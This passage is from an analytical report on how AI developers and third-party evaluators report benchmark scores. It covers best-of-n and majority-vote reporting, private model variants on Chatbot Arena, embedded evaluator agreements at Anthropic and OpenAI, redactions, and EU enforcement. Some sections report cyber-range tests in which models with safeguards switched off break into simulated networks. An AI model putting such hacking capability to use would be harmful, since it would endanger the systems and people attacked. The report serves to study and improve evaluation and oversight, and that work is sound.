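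*Annals* objected more persuasively that registry entries are often vague or out of date. The team itself found three different sets of planned outcomes for one trial, all from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. But such conflicts are a reason for the trial's paper to explain which set the researchers used. The team also appears to have checked carefully, since it knows of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it recorded.

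All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, and *JAMA* said it carefully checked papers against their protocols. Even so, 11 of its 13 trials needed a letter. Someone therefore needs to review editors' checks as well, and a journal could make this easier by publishing the completed form next to the paper and naming the person who verified it.

Outsiders could write these letters only because trials leave a dated public record of what the researchers planned. Most chatbot studies leave no such record, so critics have nothing to compare the paper with and the journal has no grounds for a correction. To be able to correct such a paper later, a journal has to ask for a dated log of every query before acceptance, while the authors still need its approval.

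## Developers' model cards and the commercial pressure on them

Developers publish their own model cards, usually on the day they release the model. No outsider can hold a card back until the developer adds a missing detail, as a journal can with a chatbot study. High scores are valuable to the developer on release day, and it risks very little by leaving out how many attempts went into them. In two well-documented disputes over such scores, the critics made some good points but could not penalise anyone.

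### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document, but today's are much longer. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, has more than 200 pages. About 40 of them cover capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and most of the rest cover safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has about 70 pages on topics such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception before it covers the model's most dangerous capabilities.

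The developer chooses the tests, the model version and the results that go into the card. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card itself. It tested either Mythos 5.1, to measure the model's underlying abilities, or Fable 5.1, which has more safeguards, to show what ordinary users get. It noted which one it had used. Rules in California and the EU now influence what large developers publish about severe risks, but developers still have fairly wide discretion over how they report an ordinary coding score.

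Anthropic generally took other companies' scores from those companies' published results or from public leaderboards. This saves a lot of money, but when one developer publishes the best of five runs, its rivals may copy the inflated score into their own tables. A developer that reports averages can then look worse than a competitor in its own model card.

### Finding the details behind a score

Many people first see a model's score on its launch page rather than in its model card. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skills. xAI's launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), gives 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table compares the information beside two of these scores with Anthropic's entry for Mythos 5.1 on command-line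 tasks.

| Item | Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (system card) | GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 (first paragraph of launch page) | Grok 3 on AIME 2025 (main text of launch post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Named, with its safeguards described | Named | Named, as a model still in training |
| Number of items | 66 | No | No |
| Attempts per item | Ten | No | 64 |
| Number of runs | Total not stated | No | No |
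| Settings | Effort, temperature and top-p | No | "Highest level of test-time compute" |
| Aggregation | Average | No | Majority vote |
| Selection rule | No | No | No |
| Uncertainty | Standard error, method not explained | No | No |

This compares a technical document with two announcements, so it doesn't rank the companies. Token limits don't really belong in an opening paragraph, and OpenAI's page has numbered notes, but many readers will remember the 98% and never look at the notes.

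### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues' database covers far more scores, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether each had the basic details needed to repeat the test. These were the temperature and token limit, plus the scaffold, the plan and the limits on the agent if it was an agent test. At least one detail was missing for 96.5% of the combinations.

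This check was undemanding, since a result could pass without reporting a seed, a number of runs or a selection rule. Developers did even worse than other evaluators. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and a third party. In those pairs, 16.6% of the basic fields were filled in for the third parties' results and 0.0% for the developers'.

Part of the gap may come from how the database was built. Reuel and colleagues used software to convert records from three common evaluation programs, scraped leaderboards, and accepted contributions from volunteers. Evaluation programs can save the settings automatically, so a third party that uses one may get credit for disclosure without having thought about it. A developer that states its temperature setting deep inside a PDF gets credit only if whoever entered the score also copied the setting.

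An average of exactly zero is also a little suspicious. Developers do sometimes give the temperature, as Anthropic did for Terminal-Bench, so a complete database should probably contain at least a few examples. A blank can be correct, because some newer models have no adjustable temperature. The 180 pairs are less than 0.4% of those in the database, so they may not be typical.

Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That seems right, but a platform that systematically drew on company PDFs would probably have more information. It is safest to conclude that people who compare models on leaderboards and similar sites usually can't see how anyone sampled the outputs. Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because third parties also left five out of six fields empty.

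### What developers report about elicitation

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation in their safety tests, using the EU's Code of Practice as the standard.

| Company and model | Repeated attempts and computing time | Other elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | pass@5 on a virology test; flexible token limits in cyber tests | Tools, scaffolds, prompts revised after failures, versions without safeguards |
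| OpenAI, GPT-5 | pass@12 in cyber tests; several attempts in tests of AI self-improvement | Tools; also scaffolds, prompts and special training, but not which tests used them |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 50 retries in deception tests; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 of two hours in machine-learning tests | Tools, scaffolds, varied prompts |
| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok 4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

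The three companies at the top gave numbers of attempts for at least some of their tests. Disclosure can help a developer on tests of dangerous capabilities, where it usually wants a low score, because reporting that a model failed even with twelve attempts makes the low score more convincing. On a launch benchmark the developer wants a high score, and disclosing twelve attempts makes it less impressive. The same company could therefore be open about attempts in one section of its model card and vague in another without anyone planning it.

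The five companies in the last row may report attempts elsewhere, as xAI did for Grok 3's mathematics score. Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 have downloadable weights, so outsiders can run their own tests, but they would need the original settings to reproduce a published score. All eight models are now more than a year old, and their developers' habits may have changed.

### Reasons for leaving details out

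OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after a closed press briefing earlier that day. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) covered the release within hours, using launch materials that OpenAI had supplied in advance. Journalists on that schedule cannot repeat a benchmark, so the first reports depend heavily on the developer's own account.

The leading models also have similar scores. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, put the model about two points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and three ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On the 500-question test in the earlier example, publishing the best of five runs adds 1.7 points. Gains of that size could easily change rankings that customers and investors look at.

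Deadlines also cause honest mistakes. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed "max effort" as the level at which Fable 5 had performed best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "high effort". A penalty would do little to prevent such mistakes, and a form that the evaluation software fills in automatically would probably do more.

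Repeated runs cost money, though less than developers might suggest. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model produced 275 million output tokens on the company's tests, which comes to $11,000 at $40 per million. The 28.3 billion input tokens would add at least $4,500, even if all of them qualified for the 98% discount on repeated text. Five rounds would cost at least $78,000 at list prices. A university department might struggle to pay this, but the model's developer pays only for its own computing.

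Commercial secrecy justifies withholding some details better than others. A rival could learn something useful from a clever prompt or scaffold, but very little from the number of times a developer ran a test.

### Reasons for disclosure

A large customer needs to know how a score was produced because it will have to pay for the same procedure. If a model needs a majority vote of 64 answers to reach its advertised accuracy, each question costs about 64 times as much as a single answer. The customer can also test the model on its own work before signing a contract, and a developer that has exaggerated will look bad.

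Outsiders also check some claims. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got much lower scores than OpenAI had published. Reiter concludes that OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but made comparisons with other systems meaningless. Independent rankings also weaken the incentive to exaggerate, because they give readers another score to consult.

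Other outsiders read the cards closely. Anthropic released its newest models on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputed one of the company's risk judgements and asked what biology results would have triggered its next safety threshold. A developer that expects this kind of review has a reason to be careful about what it does report.

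We can put the choice as a comparison. Let $G$ be what a developer gains by leaving out a detail, after subtracting any goodwill it would have earned by being open. Let $p$ be the chance that someone finds out, and $L$ what the developer then loses. A developer that cared only about money would leave the detail out whenever

$$G > p \times L.$$

Suppose that publishing the best of five runs brings in an extra $2 million in sales, and that there is a 2% chance anyone discovers the other four. Being caught would have to cost the developer more than $100 million to deter it. If an outsider held the run records and the chance of discovery rose to 50%, a loss of just over $4 million would be enough. These figures are invented, and real companies also employ people who would refuse to mislead customers. But the example shows why access to records matters, since making discovery 25 times as likely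 is probably easier than making the penalty 25 times as large.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, the organisation behind it, converts the votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) called it one of the most influential leaderboards in the field and said that billions of dollars of investment were being judged on its scores.

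*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) revealed that some developers were privately testing several variants of a model on LMArena. A developer could then publish the score of the variant it preferred and leave the others off the leaderboard. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. In November 2024 they asked LMArena why one of Cohere's models was getting so few votes, and they learned of the private testing in those discussions.

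From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected a sample of the Arena's contests and counted the unnamed models. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the one for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The team didn't have the variants' final scores, so they could show that the rules allowed Meta to pick the highest scorer, but not that it had done so.

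They also point to how quickly the top-ranked model changed. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model on November 20 and another Google model on November 21. They think a company is unlikely to take first place twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once.

The team submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to see how much private testing could help. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

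LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the gap between the identical copies' scores is ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But a developer exploits that noise when it tests several copies and publishes the best one.

LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, though more variants should give a larger gain. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which Singh's team chose arbitrarily.

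LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants, with 3,000 votes each, adds about 11 points to a model's score. A rough calculation gives a similar result: with 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would score, on average, 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. A lead of that size corresponds to winning 52% of the votes. It can move a model past several close rivals, but it won't make a poor model look excellent.

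Developers usually test variants that differ, however, and choosing the best of these can raise their score more than choosing among identical copies. LMArena defends this practice because it helps developers find their best model, which is fair as long as customers get the variant that earned the score. LMArena's stated policy is to publish results only for publicly available models, but Singh and colleagues argue that nothing guaranteed that developers sold the version listed.

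LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If LMArena pools old and new votes, half of the bias remains when there are as many new votes as old ones. The bias therefore takes time to fade, and a developer gets most of its publicity at launch. In its launch post for Grok 3, xAI cited an Arena score of 1402 and mentioned that an early version, codenamed "chocolate", had topped the leaderboard.

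Private testing also let developers collect the prompts that visitors typed. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they then raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that the related test is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that scores on the Arena itself would rise. Even so, the prompts would give a developer a reason to enter extra variants, whichever scored best.

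The two sides disagree about whether the policy was secret. LMArena published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and says any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena had room for. It helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues found no private models from universities and suspect that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the old wording had not made this clear.

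Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. LMArena offered only to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, and only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

LMArena's reply announced no penalty for Meta or anyone else, and according to LMArena none of them had broken a rule. *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS later in 2025. The abstract of that version attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" and no longer names Meta.

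This case is unusual because an outsider, LMArena, already had a record of every variant a developer had entered. It could have listed the number of variants next to each published score. Verification would have been easy, but no rule required disclosure.

### The majority-vote scores for Grok 3

In February 2025, xAI announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME with its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", which takes the most common of 64 answers to each question. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores on both measures.

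| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | Not given |

xAI presented the majority-vote scores as evidence that its models had beaten OpenAI's. An OpenAI employee objected publicly that xAI was comparing them with o3-mini's 86.6%. On single attempts, o3-mini was ahead of both Grok models. The majority vote also reversed the order of xAI's own two models.

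The xAI co-founder Igor Babushkin replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts as well. Tech Edition (2025) notes that OpenAI's earlier comparisons were mainly between its own models. That makes them less unfair to competitors, though they could still mislead customers. An independent researcher then made a fuller chart showing nearly every model's majority-vote score.

xAI hadn't hidden its method, since the text of its post named it right next to the 93.3%. The problem was the comparison. A reader who didn't know what "cons@64" meant would assume that the models had taken the same test in the same way. The exaggeration was also fairly unnecessary. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini on three other tests in its usual mode, without the extra answers.

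Naming the method didn't fully explain the scores either. The AIME has 30 questions across two papers. A score of 93.3% fits 28 correct answers, but Grok 3 mini's 90.8% falls between 27 correct answers (90.0%) and 28, so it can't come from one majority vote per question. xAI may have averaged several votes or given partial credit for ties. Neither would be suspicious, but xAI doesn't explain the score in the main text of the post.

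None of the critics could make xAI change its chart. An OpenAI employee could complain and a researcher could draw a better chart, but xAI faced only some bad publicity during a launch that was getting plenty of attention anyway. In terms of the earlier formula, the penalty was tiny even though detection was almost certain.

xAI did present its next major model more clearly. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports separate scores of 25.4% for Grok 4 on its own, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% for a version that uses several agents. The criticism may have helped, but xAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to separate the last score, because the version with several agents had its own name, Grok 4 Heavy.

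*The table was honest*, an anonymous blog post from Onyx Digital Intelligence, looked for cherry-picking on xAI's launch page for Grok 4.6 in August 2026. Instead it found a table of ten benchmarks in which competitors had the best score on seven. According to a footnote, the competitors' scores were "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". One blog post is weak evidence of a change in attitude, but xAI had at least stated a selection rule for its rivals' scores. The rule, which doesn't cover xAI's own scores, is generous to rivals but also favours whichever of them exaggerated most.

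Corrections have become more visible too. Anthropic recorded its mistake about Vending-Bench in a dated changelog at the front of the card, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a changelog. Keeping one takes little effort and lets readers who have already relied on a score see whether the developer has changed anything, but developers correct only the errors that they notice or that someone else can prove.

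## Third-party evaluators

If a developer reports only the best of five runs, a third-party evaluator is the outsider most likely to find the other four. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the companies, where they can read records that journals and conferences don't ask for. But both companies kept some control over what the evaluators publish, and no evaluator can order a developer to disclose anything.

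### What an evaluator can verify

"Independent evaluation" can mean running a new test, repeating the developer's test or reading the developer's records. They verify very different things.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart CAISI and the research institute Epoch AI all run their own tests. They can therefore state all eight items of a sampling disclosure for their own scores, but they don't learn how a developer got a different score. Their scores are still useful because the evaluators don't profit from high ones, and Reuel and colleagues found that few scores come from more than one party.

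Repeating a developer's test can show that something is missing from the disclosure, as Cuadron's rerun of OpenAI's o1 did. But it rarely shows what is missing, and it usually can't detect a best-of-five score.

Only someone who reads the records can directly check the number of runs, and the same is true of other kinds of evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's summary of an internal staff survey had counted a missing response as a negative one, an error that testing the model could not have revealed.

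| Item | Repeating the developer's test | Reading the developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Only if the developer supplies the same version | Yes |
| Number of items | Yes, if the questions are available | Yes |
| Attempts per item | Sometimes, if the score is far too high for one attempt | Yes |
| Number of runs | No | Yes, if the records are complete |
| Settings | Only whether they give a similar score | Yes |
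| Aggregation | Only whether it gives a similar score | Yes |
| Selection rule | No | Yes, if the records are complete |
| Uncertainty | Roughly, from new runs | Yes, by recalculating it |

An evaluator who works in the developer's offices is more likely to notice missing records, because it can ask several employees the same question or look for computing jobs with no matching result.

### How evaluators report their own sampling

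Evaluators face the same temptations as developers on a smaller scale, because dramatic findings get more attention. Their recent reports disclose the number of attempts and token limits fairly well.

AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers its hardest range so far. Both models solved it "in every completed run" with their cyber safeguards switched off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra starting access.

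Counting only "completed" runs is a form of selection, because it leaves out any run that stopped early. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth.

Readers can calculate how much the excluded run matters. The textbook standard error doesn't work here because it is zero when the score is 100%, which would make 11 successes out of 11 look like certainty. An exact method instead gives the range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result. For 11 out of 11, the 95% interval is 72% to 100%. If we count the stopped run as a failure, 11 out of 12 gives 62% to just under 100%. Either way, GPT-6 Astra can clearly break into this network more often than not.

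Excluding broken runs isn't always so harmless. A struggling model may work for longer, which gives the infrastructure more time to fail. Dropping the stopped runs would then remove more failures than successes. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs they excluded and why, as happened here.

An earlier AISI report on a 32-step range called The Last Ones is more detailed. Claude Mythos Preview solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI plotted each model's progress against the tokens it had used, up to 100 million, and stated how many runs each line was based on.

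Those numbers matter because AISI didn't give every model the same number of full-budget runs. Three models, including Mythos Preview, had ten runs up to the full 100 million tokens. Three older ones had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. A model with a 10% chance of solving the range in each full-budget run would solve it at least once in ten runs 65% of the time, but in five runs only 41% of the time. Whether a model is the "first model to solve" a range therefore depends partly on how many runs each model got.

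The shaded bands on AISI's chart also need care because they extend from the worst run to the best, so they tend to widen as the number of runs increases. If results are roughly normal, a band from five runs will be about a third narrower than one from 15, so an older model would appear to become more consistent beyond 10 million tokens even if it hadn't. AISI marked the point where the number of runs falls, so a careful reader can avoid this mistake.

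Token limits also affect claims about capability trends. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the estimate along with the limit of 2.5 million tokens that it was based on. AISI allowed 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, on The Last Ones.

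Some evaluators now decide how many runs to do based on the results so far. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test where the uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. This is a sensible way to save money, but readers need to know the stopping rule. If an evaluator stopped at the first success, or after five attempts without one, and reported successes divided by attempts, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would score 36% on average.

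*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on one set of tests, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another set, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once", which is a pass@k score. Such scores depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model with only a 30% chance of solving each challenge per attempt would be expected to solve 20 of the 22 with seven attempts at each, but only six or seven with one attempt at each.

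METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic deals well with a different kind of selection, the choice between analyses. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. By publishing the alternatives, METR let readers see how much its choices affected the estimate, which the interval alone doesn't show.

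Evaluators also leave out basic details. METR's report on GPT-5 didn't make clear which version METR had tested. Sato, who works at METR, answered in an online discussion that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would be good to specify this.

### The access agreements of 2026

An evaluator can read a developer's records only on terms the developer accepts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

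Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they have company equipment and can use internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

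OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

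The details vary a lot between evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of the arrangement's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many past transcripts | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and evaluation results |
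| Redaction | Certain sensitive information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to explain redactions | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions | Yes |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | No results on internal-only models | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

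METR also has an agreement with OpenAI. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

These terms would limit what evaluators could publish about discarded runs. Suppose OpenAI tested five versions of a model, released the one with the best score and kept the others for internal use. Transluce might see all five results, but its agreement would stop it publishing those of the four unreleased versions. If an OpenAI employee told Apollo Research about those four, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found the evidence itself, for example in the logs. If OpenAI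 refused to confirm it, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

Third-party evaluators are also unlikely to check how outputs were sampled. OpenAI's four agreements are about alignment and safeguards, and METR's published work at Anthropic is about risk. Those are reasonable priorities for a few people with limited time, but developers gain most by exaggerating their launch-day scores in coding and mathematics, which go largely unchecked.

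An easy improvement would be for the developer to make a specific claim and the evaluator to test it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. The same method would suit sampling. A developer could write "we started five runs and report all of them", and an evaluator with access to the logs could confirm it without revealing any prompts or training methods.

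### What redaction leaves for readers

METR spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. Anthropic could redact anything non-public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

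METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what they are missing, but they can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. This is a serious limit because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have read it differently.

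The access revealed that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it had told the public that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement left out this uncertainty, and only someone who had read both versions could tell. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

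Redactions can be much less damaging. Sato lists what METR removed from its GPT-5 report, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, and says none of it affected METR's conclusions. An evaluator can also review a company's redactions. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed, among other things, whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for each kind of redaction.

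A developer can avoid having its redactions reviewed by leaving the evidence out of the report entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence but contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR did not review whether the company should have left that evidence out. An unreported run would usually be left out rather than redacted, so a right to review redactions wouldn't cover it.

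### Are evaluators independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

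METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Other funders can pay for such work, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But both evaluators accept free computing from the companies they assess. METR also uses the access and tokens that AI companies give it for research and engineering, so it would lose more than the assessments if a company withdrew them.

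Dependence on access is harder to dismiss. OpenAI had to approve each member of Transluce's team, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. An evaluator that offends a developer may not be invited back, and this risk may soften its criticism without its intending to. METR nevertheless wrote in its review of Anthropic's February risk report that the evidence was inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. This shows that METR will criticise a developer, but it might criticise more if the law guaranteed its access.

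Evaluators have also had too little time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that they often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. OpenAI replies that it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. But a short deadline also limits the number of runs. If a model fails a task in all five attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate still reaches 52%. If it failed all twelve of twelve attempts, the upper limit would be 26%.

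Working inside the company helps evaluators because they no longer have to wait for a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies, and METR intends to repeat the assessments on a schedule that doesn't depend on releases. The companies still approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

The shortage of people will take longer to fix. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. New evaluators are joining, but Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

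### Why exposing a gap doesn't fill it

An evaluator that finds an unreported run can ask the developer to disclose it, and this sometimes works. After METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic planned changes to the public version, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one. Anthropic had a reason to cooperate, because a favourable review is worth having and the corrections took little work. Adding a run count takes just as little, so a request might often be enough when the omission was an oversight.

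The risk of discovery is less likely to be enough to ensure disclosure when omitting sampling details helps the developer. An evaluator with access to the records makes discovery much more likely, but it can't fine anyone, withdraw a product or reject a score, so being caught may have few consequences for the developer. If the developer can also redact the finding, the public may never learn of it.

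The agreements provide some ways to apply pressure. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. That committee may well have more influence over OpenAI than bad publicity, but it belongs to the organisation under review. The EU's Code of Practice gives external evaluators a formal role, and METR provides technical assistance to the AI Office, so evaluators' expertise can also reach a body with legal powers.

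Outside pressure has not yet led to the release of the full November assessment. On November 27, 2026, the chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The company replied a week later that it couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work." METR has seen the evidence, but the terms of its access don't allow it to publish what Anthropic redacted.

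## The EU Code of Practice and its enforcement

Unlike METR, which could read Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed, the AI Office can demand documents and access to models without a developer's consent. It has had this power since August 2, 2026, and the European Commission, which it belongs to, can fine a developer that refuses or gives a false answer. Of the five enforcers, it has the strongest formal powers. But nothing in the Code of Practice expressly calls for developers to report how many times they ran a test, and no fine or formal finding of a breach had become public by early December 2026.

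### The Act, the Code and who has signed

The legal duties come from the EU's AI Act, which covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever that company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including the results of the model's evaluation, with some exemptions for open models.

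Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with *systemic risk*, roughly those that are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations has systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Code of Practice supplies details that Articles 53 and 55 leave out about how to run and report tests. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright help developers show that they comply with Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter does the same for Article 55, so it matters only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

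Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

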